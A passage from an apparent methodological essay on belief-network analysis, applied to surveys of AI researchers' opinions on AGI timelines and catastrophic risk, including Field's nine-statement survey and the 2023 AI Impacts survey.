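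Neither measure can distinguish one bundle of beliefs from two. Imagine a survey with two questions on when AGI will arrive and two on how dangerous it will be. In one population, all six pairs of answers correlate at 0.3. In another, the two timing questions correlate at 0.9, the two danger questions correlate at 0.9, and timing is uncorrelated with danger. In both populations, the average correlation is 0.3 and the first dimension accounts for 47.5% of the variance. But in the second, knowing a researcher's timeline doesn't help predict how dangerous she thinks AGI will be. The difference appears in the second dimension, which accounts for 17.5% of the variance in the first population and 47.5% in the second. Evidence that opinions on AI form a single bundle therefore needs to include the individual correlations, or at least the second dimension, as well as an overall score.

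### Which belief is in the middle?

*Belief Network Analysis* (Boutyline and Vaisey, 2017), which is also a chapter of Boutyline's thesis, *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture* (2017), is the best-known study to use these networks. It tests two accounts of how Americans acquire political opinions. The linguist George Lakoff had argued that people understand government through ideas about family, so that a belief in strict parenting produces conservative politics and a belief in nurturing parenting produces liberal politics. Converse and Zaller argued instead that people first learn which political side they are on and then pick up opinions from its leaders. The center of the network should be beliefs about parenting if Lakoff is right, and political identity if Converse and Zaller are.

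Boutyline and Vaisey showed that the belief with the highest total constraint, the sum of its absolute correlations with all the others, is not always the center of the network. In their model, a person starts with one central belief, derives a few beliefs from it, and derives more from those. The central belief has a variance of 1, and each new belief equals its parent plus a random error with variance ε. Two beliefs derived directly from the center correlate with it at 1/√(1 + ε) and with each other at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 1, these correlations are 0.71 and 0.5, and the center has the highest total. But if the person then derives three more beliefs from each of those two, the center has the highest total only if ε is below about 0.98. With larger errors, a belief derived directly from the center can have a higher total because it correlates strongly with the beliefs derived from it.

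They therefore measured how often a belief lies on the shortest route between two others. They defined the length of a link as:

length = 1/r²

A correlation of 0.5 gives a length of 4, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a length of 100. The length of a route is the sum of its links. In the model with ε equal to 1, two beliefs at the ends of different branches correlate at 1/3, so the direct link between them has a length of 9. Each correlates with the center at 1/√3, a length of 3, so the route through the center is only 6. A belief's betweenness centrality is the proportion of all pairs of other beliefs whose shortest route passes through it:

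betweenness of a belief = (pairs of other beliefs with a shortest route through it) / ((k − 1)(k − 2)/2)

It runs from 0 to 1. A related score for the whole network, centralization, is highest when a single belief lies on every route and lowest when all beliefs are equally central.

Boutyline and Vaisey applied this to 1,543 respondents in the 2000 ANES, the survey that earlier researchers had used to support Lakoff. They began with 46 questions and merged the most closely related ones, which left 40 beliefs and 780 links. They used polychoric correlations for ordered answers. Their calculations included every link, and they left out correlations below 0.15 only when they drew the graph.

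| Belief | Betweenness centrality |
|---|---|
| Ideological identity (liberal to conservative) | 0.35 |
| Limited government | 0.12 |
| Gay rights | 0.10 |
| All three parenting questions together | 0.07 |

Ideological identity lay on the shortest routes between about 260 of the 741 pairs of other beliefs. It was between a cluster of opinions on welfare, equality and the size of government and another on abortion, gay rights and religion. Two of the three parenting questions had a centrality of zero, meaning they lay on no shortest route between other beliefs.

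To check that this result did not depend on the particular sample, they drew 1,000 new samples from the same respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. Ideological identity was the most central belief in every one. They also ran 1,000 tests that each removed 12 random beliefs other than ideological identity, and it reliably stayed at the center. When they removed ideological identity, no other belief reliably replaced it.

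The result counts heavily against Lakoff's account, but it is less certain that ideological identity is always the center of American opinion. *The Contextual Activation of Belief Networks* compared the ANES with another long-running American survey, the General Social Survey, in presidential election years from 2000 to 2016. Ideology was at the center in the ANES, but gay rights had been the most central belief in the General Social Survey since 2008. The paper's explanation is that major events activate different core beliefs, which people then use to organize the rest. The two surveys also contain different questions, and a belief can be central only among the beliefs its survey measures. Political identity was also central in New Zealand. Using seven waves of a survey there, Brandt, Sibley and Osborne found in *What is central to political belief system networks?* that attachments to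 political groups and labels were more central than positions on issues.

A survey of AI researchers could easily leave out whatever plays this role for them. If it asked about goals, control and timelines but not about which camp respondents identified with, some technical belief would score highest, and readers might mistake it for the source of the others.

### Does everyone have the same network?

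A single network for a whole population could hide groups that organize their opinions differently, as Veerman argued about Denmark. Boutyline and Vaisey looked for such groups by dividing the ANES respondents 16 times, by traits such as income, education, race, religion, region and political knowledge, and building a separate network for each of the 44 groups. They then compared groups from the same division, such as men and women. Of the 780 correlations, 535 were statistically significant among both men and women, and only 2 of these had opposite signs.

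The other comparisons were similar. In the typical comparison, 98.7% of the correlations that were significant in both groups had the same sign. The lowest figures came from comparing Black respondents with everyone else (89.5%) and people with high political knowledge with those with low knowledge (87.4%). Only 11 of the 44 networks had a statistically reliable center, and in all 11 it was ideological identity. Boutyline and Vaisey concluded that the political beliefs of American groups either follow the liberal–conservative pattern or have little organization. Well-informed respondents had an average absolute correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the full sample, which fits Converse's account.

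The comparison counts only correlations that are significant in both groups, so a link that is strong in one group and absent in the other doesn't count as a difference in pattern. That suits the theory being tested, in which people further from politics simply have fewer links. The comparison could also miss groups that cut across all 16 divisions, although a separate test for hidden patterns in the whole sample found no sign of them.

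Other researchers search for the groups directly. Relational class analysis, which the sociologist Amir Goldberg introduced in 2011, sorts respondents by which of their opinions go together, regardless of which side they take. Boutyline later proposed correlational class analysis, a simpler version that correlates people instead of items. Suppose three researchers rate their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5.

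| Statement | Ines | Viktor | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always switch off a misbehaving AI | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The catastrophic risks are overstated | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AGI will arrive within ten years | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ines and Viktor disagree about everything, and the correlation between their columns is −1. The method ignores the sign and puts them in the same class because they agree about which opinions belong together, even though they take opposite sides. Priya trusts the off switch but fears that the people in charge won't use it. Her correlation with both of them is 0, so she belongs in a different class.

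These methods can find groups that don't exist. Boutyline and Vaisey imagine a survey with two unrelated yes-or-no questions. If a program puts everyone who gave the same answer twice into one class and everyone else into another, the answers will correlate perfectly in the first class and perfectly negatively in the second, even though the questions are unrelated. Boutyline and Vaisey raised this objection to an influential study by Delia Baldassarri and Goldberg, which had divided Americans into "ideologues", "alternatives" and "agnostics". The alternatives supposedly combined economic and moral opinions in their own way, but only 3 of their 48 average correlations between different subjects were negative, and those 3 were weak.

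Evidence from Europe better supports the idea of several patterns. In *The nature and structure of European belief systems*, Van Noord, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2025) applied correlational class analysis to 23 countries and found between two and five belief systems in each. These fell into two broad groups. Economic and cultural opinions were positively associated in the first group and negatively associated in the second. The second group's members were less educated, and more of them voted for the populist far right or did not vote. Opinions were about as strongly associated in both groups, contrary to what Converse's theory would predict.

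Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, compared belief networks for 23 countries using the 2016 European Social Survey. They built each network in three ways: from ordinary rank correlations, from partial correlations with the weakest links removed, and by a Bayesian method that keeps only the links the data support well. They relied mainly on the Bayesian method. People's position on the left–right scale correlated with their other beliefs in a consistent direction in Western Europe, but much less clearly in Eastern Europe. They then simulated populations of 2,000 people who adjusted their beliefs to fit together. When the simulated people cared a lot about consistency and little about what others thought, Western networks produced much more polarization than Eastern ones. The simulation shows that a tight network could contribute to polarization, but it rests on the assumption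 that links between beliefs in a national survey also operate within each person.

Political parties may explain part of this variation. Bertero points out that in a two-party system both sides tend to teach the same combinations, one by supporting a pair of policies and the other by opposing both. In a system with many parties, voters can learn several combinations. He therefore separates tightness, the strength of the connections, from consensus, how far different groups connect the same opinions in the same way. Warncke (2025) compared 38 European countries between 2002 and 2020 and found that the coherence of national opinion varied systematically with relations between parties and citizens. Warncke estimates that just under a third of this effect comes from how central ideological labels are in each country. AI researchers have no parties to teach them a standard set of combinations,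 so they may not all share one pattern, regardless of the American results.

### Answers as nodes, and links as causes

A single correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. Suppose the researchers most afraid of AI and those most excited by it both want much more government spending on it, while moderates want less. Fear could then have zero correlation with support for spending, even though the two are related. Response Item Networks (ResIN) avoid this problem by making each possible answer a node. Two questions with five answers each have up to 25 links between them instead of one, and the graph places answers close together if the same people tend to choose them. *A broken egg of US political beliefs* applies ResIN to American opinion and reports that it shows the development of polarization in much more detail than ordinary belief networks do. However, each link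 is based on fewer people, since only some respondents choose any particular answer.

All these networks describe patterns across a population. The Causal Attitude Network model is a theory of what happens inside a person. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, proposed that beliefs, feelings and behavior toward something influence one another directly, and that people are under some pressure to make them consistent. They borrowed the mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Each reaction has a state of 1 if the person endorses it and −1 if not, and each combination of states has an energy:

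energy = −(sum of threshold × state) − (sum of weight × state × state, over linked pairs)

The threshold is a person's inclination to endorse a reaction regardless of the others, and the weight is the strength of a link. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−energy), so combinations with lower energy are more common. If two beliefs have thresholds of zero and a link of weight 0.5, the energy is −0.5 when they match and 0.5 when they don't, so they match about 73% of the time. With a weight of 1, they match about 88% of the time. In this theory, a strong attitude is one with strong connections, and it resists change because each belief helps hold the others in place.

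In an initial test, Dalege and colleagues examined 2,257 Americans' reactions to the 1984 presidential candidates. They predicted a "small-world" network, with tight clusters of similar reactions and a few shortcuts between clusters. Their index of this structure was 1.16 for Ronald Reagan and 1.25 for Walter Mondale, slightly above the highest values expected from random networks (1.13 and 1.19). These results modestly support the predicted structure but don't establish that the links are causal, because the answers would also correlate if one hidden attitude, such as liking Reagan, drove them all. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) presents a later theory that extends the approach to include the beliefs of the people around someone.

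### How a tight network can mislead

Even a network from a large, careful survey may not describe how anyone thinks. For example, researchers who expect AGI soon might generally be more worried about it than researchers who expect it late. Then a new AI system is released that is more capable than they had expected but also behaves unusually well in safety tests. Each researcher now expects AGI sooner but is a little less worried about it. Across the group, earlier forecasts still go with more worry, even though each researcher's worry fell as her own forecast moved earlier.

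Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, examined whether political opinions correlate the same way between people as they do within a person over time. They used Dutch and American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly over six months to ten years, and separated stable differences between people from changes within them. Correlations between people were larger than those within people, and some had the opposite sign. Correlations from a single survey, which nearly all belief networks use, mostly resembled the ones between people.

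Grossmann (2022), introducing an interview with Brandt in *How we connect our political beliefs*, gives the example that Americans who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty. Someone who changed her mind about one would not necessarily reconsider the other. Static constraint is therefore limited evidence of dynamic constraint. Repeated interviews help, but they also can't establish cause, since an outside event, like the AI system in the example above, may change two beliefs at once.

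Near-duplicate questions make opinions look more tightly connected than they are. If four items all correlate at 0.1, the average correlation is 0.1. If the researcher adds a reworded version of the first item, which correlates with it at 0.9 and with the others at 0.1, the average rises to 0.18. The share of variance on the first dimension also rises, from 32.5% to about 40%, although nobody's opinions have changed. A survey with three differently worded questions about whether AI could escape control would have this problem. Boutyline and Vaisey reduced it by combining items that correlated at 0.6 or more. In *Measuring the Influence of Beliefs in Belief Networks*, Tomašević (2021) proposed a statistical check for redundant items before building the network. Such checks need some judgment, because two items can also correlate highly when people closely connect two separate ideas, which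 is what the researcher hopes to measure.

Estimates of individual links are unreliable in small samples. If the measured correlation between two items is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.46 with 111 respondents, and from about 0.25 to 0.35 with 1,543. Centrality estimates are even less reliable, because a small change in one link can redirect many shortest routes. Among the 398 ANES respondents with low political knowledge, religiosity had the highest centrality, but the confidence intervals were so wide that its centrality was statistically indistinguishable from that of nearly every other belief.

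Chance also raises the average absolute correlation. Random errors are as often negative as positive, but taking absolute values makes them all look like constraint. Even if opinions are unrelated, a survey of n people will have an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, which is roughly 0.15 for 30 people, 0.08 for 111 and 0.025 for 1,000. A few dozen experts would therefore look more constrained than a thousand members of the public even if neither group's opinions were connected. Vague questions lower the average by weakening real correlations, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

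A high centrality score is also weak evidence that a belief influences the others. Suppose five worries about AI are unrelated, and a sixth item, overall concern, is their average. Overall concern will correlate at about 0.45 with each worry, while the worries won't correlate with one another. Every route between two worries then runs through overall concern, so it has the maximum centrality of 1. But changing it directly wouldn't affect the worries, because it only summarizes them. P(doom) could easily be in the same position in a network of AI researchers' opinions, because many people arrive at it by combining their other beliefs. Boutyline and Vaisey acknowledge the same possibility for ideological identity, which might be a label people choose after forming their opinions. They rely on other researchers' experiments and repeated surveys to argue that it isn't, and describe their own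 method as "a test of structure rather than causality".

Finally, mixing two groups can create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose eight researchers, four from a safety institute and four from a technology company, rate two statements from 1 to 5.

| | Safety institute | Company |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive soon | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |

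At the institute, two researchers gave the first statement a 3 and two gave it a 5. In each pair, one researcher gave the second statement a 3 and the other gave it a 5, so the correlation is 0. It is also 0 at the company. But the correlation among all eight researchers is 0.5, because the institute's average is 4 on both statements and the company's is 2.

The general formula uses covariance, which is the correlation before the researcher divides by the spread of the two items. If a proportion p of the sample belongs to one group, the covariance for everyone is the weighted average of the covariances inside the groups, plus:

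added covariance = p(1 − p) × (group difference on the first item) × (group difference on the second item)

Here p is 0.5 and both differences are 2, so the added covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Each item's variance is 1 within the groups and, by the same formula, 2 in the whole sample, so the correlation is 1/2. If the survey had five statements with this pattern, every pair would correlate at 0.5 and the first dimension would account for 60% of the variance, as in the table near the start of this section. Anyone who saw only the 60% figure would probably conclude that these researchers had tightly organized opinions.

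The bundling is real in the sense that someone who knew a researcher's answer to the first statement, but not where she worked, could predict her second answer better than chance. Once he knew her workplace, the first answer would add nothing. The overall correlation also depends on whom the survey recruits. If only a tenth of the respondents came from the institute, it would fall to 0.26 without anybody changing an opinion. If the institute's researchers scored higher on one statement and lower on the other, the added covariance would be negative and could hide a positive connection inside both groups. A researcher can check for this by calculating the correlations within each group, or by subtracting each group's average from its members' answers before building the network. The check works only for groups that the survey recorded, so a questionnaire for AI experts needs to ask where they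 work and which community they belong to.

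## Do AI researchers' opinions about risk hang together?

Field's survey recorded where its respondents worked, and it appears to be the only published survey that maps AI researchers' opinions about risk as a network. Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". The results show that several opinions about risk go together, but they are much weaker evidence that experts form two camps.

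### Nine statements and 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

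The answers probably date from the second half of 2024. Field ran the project during a summer fellowship, and some respondents read a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which came out in June 2024.

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI experts, then reworded the top nine to make the statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once before and once after reading a short passage about AI. The table shows the first ratings. AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

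| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Average | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
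| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

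Field built the network from the five statements with the strongest correlations and a question about when humanity should build AGI. He linked two items if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The tool bundle consists of the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. The agent bundle consists of the beliefs that self-preservation drives will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

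Experts who wanted AGI sooner leaned towards the tool bundle. Those who wanted it "soon" rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Field calls this variable "timelines", which is a little misleading because the question was about when people want AGI, not when they expect it. A researcher could expect AGI in three years but want it in fifty. The result therefore links beliefs about risk to a policy preference, and isn't evidence that people who forecast early AGI are more or less worried.

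The survey item closest to a forecast was the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field reports that it correlated highly with other beliefs, although it isn't one of the five in the network. But the statement combines a date with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree or disagree.

The statement about the moral status of AIs had only minimal correlations with the others. In Converse's terms, this limits the range of the belief system, because experts' views on whether AIs are dangerous poorly predict their views on whether AIs could be harmed. Safety researchers averaged 4.29 on the moral status statement and the other two groups about 3.3, although Field describes support for it as similar across the groups.

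### How strong are the links?

A correlation of 0.25 is modest. Predicting one answer from the other with a straight line gives a squared error only about 6% smaller than predicting the average every time. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.42.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole network. The nine statements and the timing question make 45 pairs, and if all ten were unrelated, fewer than one pair on average would pass Field's cutoff. The selection of statements matters more, because Field built the network from the five that correlated most strongly, which made experts' opinions look more closely connected than the full set of nine would. The paper plots the correlations for only two of the nine statements and refers readers to an online repository for the others, so readers can't calculate the average correlation or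 the share of variance on the first dimension from the paper alone.

Noise in the answers, by contrast, makes the correlation between opinions look weaker than it is. If Field's statements were only as reliable as the American policy questions of the 1970s (0.43), a measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to about 0.58 between the underlying opinions. Experts presumably answer questions about their own subject more consistently than voters answered questions about economic policy, so the true figure is probably below 0.58.

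Some of the statements are also vague. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. An expert who thinks such an event likely could still call catastrophic risks overstated if she takes "catastrophic" to mean human extinction. If respondents interpret the word in different ways, their answers to this statement will correlate less with their other answers.

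### Two bundles of statements are not two camps

Field's network groups statements, so it can't show how many groups of people there are. Suppose experts fall on a single scale from calm to alarmed, with most near the middle, and each answer depends on the expert's position plus some noise. The three statements in the tool bundle would correlate positively with one another, as would the two in the agent bundle, and correlations between the bundles would be negative. Taken literally, Field's rule for drawing links leaves out negative correlations, even strong ones. The graph would then show two separate clusters even though there was only one scale and most experts were moderate.

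People who agree with nearly any statement would strengthen this impression. AI experts may be less likely to do this than Converse's voters, but the published results don't rule it out.

The table also shows that many experts agreed with statements from both bundles. In it, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both if the same people answered the two questions. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. The combination is reasonable. An engineer can think that public fears about a bridge are exaggerated and still think that engineers should inspect it.

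Industry professionals also fit the two-worldview reading poorly. They were the group most inclined to see future AIs as tools and the risks as overstated, yet they disagreed most with the statement that safety work wastes time, even more than the safety researchers did. Both groups were so small that this ranking could be due to chance, but it isn't what one would expect if doubt about the risks went together with impatience about safety work.

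To find out whether there are two camps, a researcher would have to group people by their answers. One method is latent class analysis, which fits models with different numbers of hidden groups and compares how well each explains the combinations of answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applied it to 5,255 American adults and found four classes that differed in the pattern as well as the level of their concerns. For example, the most alarmed class had a less negative view of AI in driving than a class with only moderate concern. Field reports no such test, and a sample of 111 would be rather small for one. There doesn't seem to be a published test for AI researchers.

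### How much do the safety researchers contribute?

Field calculated separate averages for each profession but a single network for everyone. Some of the correlations could therefore come from differences between professions, as in the example of the safety institute and the company.

The paper reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, but not how many of them its averages are based on. The number is almost certainly seven, because every average for that group is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). The other averages are consistent with 55 academics and 14 people in industry.

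The pooled-groups formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much these seven people matter. Take the statements that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. Safety researchers scored 1.70 points lower than academics on the first and 1.64 points lower on the second. If everyone outside safety research answered like the academics, the added covariance is:

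0.093 × 0.907 × 1.70 × 1.64 = 0.235

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two statements' standard deviations (1.19 × 1.32 = 1.57) gives a contribution to the correlation of about 0.15. Treating industry as a third group makes little difference (0.14). The table gives the same calculation for other pairs. Field did not report these results, which follow from the published averages and standard deviations.

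| Pair of statements | Added to the correlation |
|---|---|
| Risks overstated, and can always turn AIs off | 0.15 |
| Risks overstated, and AGI too far away | 0.12 |
| Risks overstated, and tools without goals | 0.06 |
| Tools without goals, and can always turn AIs off | 0.05 |
| Self-preservation drives, and researchers should be concerned | 0.02 |
| Risks overstated, and researchers should be concerned | −0.08 |

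None of these contributions is large enough to reach the 0.25 cutoff by itself. The safety researchers account for almost none of the link between self-preservation drives and concern, and for little of the links with the belief that AIs will be tools. Experts in the same profession must therefore also have connected these opinions to some extent.

The link between opinions on overstated risks and on turning AIs off is more doubtful. If the correlation in the full sample is exactly 0.25, it is only about 0.12 within the professions; if it is 0.5, it is about 0.41 within them. The result also depends on recruitment. If opinions within each profession stayed the same, the difference between the groups would contribute only about 0.02 to the correlation in a sample with 1% safety researchers, but about 0.30 in a sample with 30%.

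Seven people are also too few to represent a profession, especially when most of them came through one fellowship. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1 on turning AIs off, the group's average would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86.

### Knowing the arguments

Field found that experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew a fair amount or more about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those with the same level of familiarity with instrumental convergence, 29% thought AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of everyone else.

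Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.23 is slightly too weak to count as a link in Field's own network, and the safety researchers probably account for part of it. About 26 respondents knew the concept of scalable oversight well, and four of them (15%) agreed that people can always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average score of 9/7 is too low for any of them to have answered 4 or 5. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the other 19 (21%) agreed. Leaving the safety researchers out would then shrink the gap between people who knew the concept and people who didn't from 26 points to about 20.

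Worry could also lead people to read about safety. The much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts found a similar association. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, point out that people may think about a danger because it already concerns them.

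### Optimists who fear extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results of that survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues took part, 15% of those contacted. All of them answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

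About 68% of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. They conclude that a single scale from optimism to pessimism is too simple to represent these views.

Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. That is 33% of all respondents, compared with 58% who gave the outcome 5% or more. So more than half of the researchers who saw a serious chance of disaster were net optimists, and asking researchers whether they expected AI to turn out well would miss them.

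This is good evidence against a split between one camp that expects doom and another that expects flourishing. It is weaker evidence against constraint, because individual researchers can be uncertain even when opinions follow a strong pattern across researchers. Suppose some researchers think advanced AI will transform the world and give 20% to each extreme, while others think it will be an ordinary technology and give 2% to each. The two probabilities would be perfectly correlated, but they would depend on how much researchers expect AI to matter, not on how optimistic they are. Field's nine statements couldn't have revealed this pattern, since none of them is about the benefits of AI.

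Other answers in the AI Impacts survey also combine in unexpected ways. About 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These questions went to different random subsets of the sample, but if both percentages hold for all the researchers, at least a quarter would give both answers. A majority also thought that one well-known version of the alignment problem was very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

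Many of the forecasts also seem not to have been firm opinions. Researchers who gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied about 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues were not certain what caused this gap. Answers that depend so heavily on wording will correlate weakly with other answers.

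### Who answered, and where they came from

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions, because he thought many of them adopted the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics did the same, the survey would exaggerate how worried researchers are.

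AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies fairly convincingly about the averages. The invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject. This evidence is less reassuring about correlations, which depend on having people from the whole range of opinion. In group B in the first section, for example, the correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from combining two calm researchers with two worried ones, since the correlation within each pair is −1.

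Even with a perfect response rate, mixing groups could create a correlation between early timelines and high risk. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. In the combined sample, people with earlier forecasts would tend to give higher probabilities of disaster even if the two were unrelated within each region. Mixing respondents from academia and industry would not have this effect on the extinction question, since both groups had a median of 5%.

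Koçak and colleagues used language models to label the conclusions that podcast guests had drawn about AI. They found 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic, and in 174 of these (17%) the guest's attitude differed between topics. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, was optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about the reliability of AI systems and their misuse by people. The remaining 83% probably overstates how uniform the guests' opinions are, because a conclusion usually makes only one point, and someone who is hopeful about one danger and gloomy about another will often say so in separate sentences.

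### Do timelines and risk go together?

If experts' opinions about AI were closely correlated, an expert's forecast for AGI would predict her estimate of the danger well. A survey from February 2026 allows a rough check of this within one camp. Before a meeting on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

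The median forecast for AGI was 2033, and the median probability of disaster was 25%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of disaster, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 respondents, the confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be moderate or nonexistent. The respondents had much in common, and half of their AGI forecasts fell between 2031 and 2036. Such a narrow range would weaken the correlation, so a more varied group of researchers might show a stronger one.

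Members of this community gave probabilities of disaster, or P(doom), ranging from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more of the field's resources spent on the danger that misaligned AI takes over, while those who expected it later tended to want less. More work on the danger that a group of people uses AI to seize power had much wider support. An outsider who took the "uncontrollable agent" view to be the community's shared belief would have guessed these priorities wrongly.

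Karger and colleagues (2026) trace economists' disagreements about AI more to the effects they expect from capable AI than to how soon they expect it. This implies that two economists can agree about the pace of progress and still expect very different effects. But it doesn't show how closely the two opinions are connected. Suppose four economists put the chance of very capable AI by 2030 at 30%, 30%, 40% and 40%. If they expect it to produce annual growth of 2%, 8%, 2% and 8% respectively, their opinions on pace and effects are uncorrelated. If they expect 2%, 2%, 8% and 8%, the correlation is perfect. In both cases the economists differ more about the effects than about the pace. Economists may also connect the two subjects differently from people who build AI systems.

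### What has changed, and what could be tested

Field's data are already old for this subject, because AI has improved a great deal since 2024. Fewer experts would probably now agree that AGI is too far away to worry about, which would change the average answers but not necessarily the correlations between answers.

Researchers may also be divided over newer questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company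 researchers. The nine statements in the earlier survey don't cover this subject, and its industry group combines researchers at leading AI companies with those at other employers.

A much better test of constraint is already possible because the anonymized answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are public. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for working with them. Every participant received the question about long-run outcomes, and about 1,700 also gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. That is enough to detect even a very weak correlation between the two answers, and to calculate it separately for each region and for academia and industry. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but the results do not seem to be out yet.

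The test will have to allow for the survey's requirement that the five outcome probabilities add up to 100%, which means a researcher who raises one has to lower another. If the five varied equally and were otherwise unrelated, any two would have a correlation of −0.25. A correlation of that size between the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would therefore be no evidence that researchers divide into optimists and pessimists. A correlation of zero would suggest that researchers who take one extreme seriously tend to take the other seriously too.

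## Are AI experts' views more tightly bound than the public's?

Converse claimed that politicians' opinions were more closely correlated with one another than the public's were. A strong correlation among AI researchers' opinions wouldn't be enough to show that they resemble those politicians, because the public's opinions about AI might be just as closely correlated. A fair test would ask both groups the same questions and compare the correlations within each group, since average answers don't measure constraint.

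The questions would also have to be equally reliable in both groups. Suppose the true correlation between two opinions is 0.5 in both groups, but the questions have a reliability of 0.8 among experts and 0.5 among the public. By the attenuation formula, the survey will show correlations of 0.40 for experts and 0.25 for the public. The experts' beliefs would then look more tightly connected only because experts answered more consistently. Researchers could measure the difference in reliability by asking some people in each group the same questions twice.

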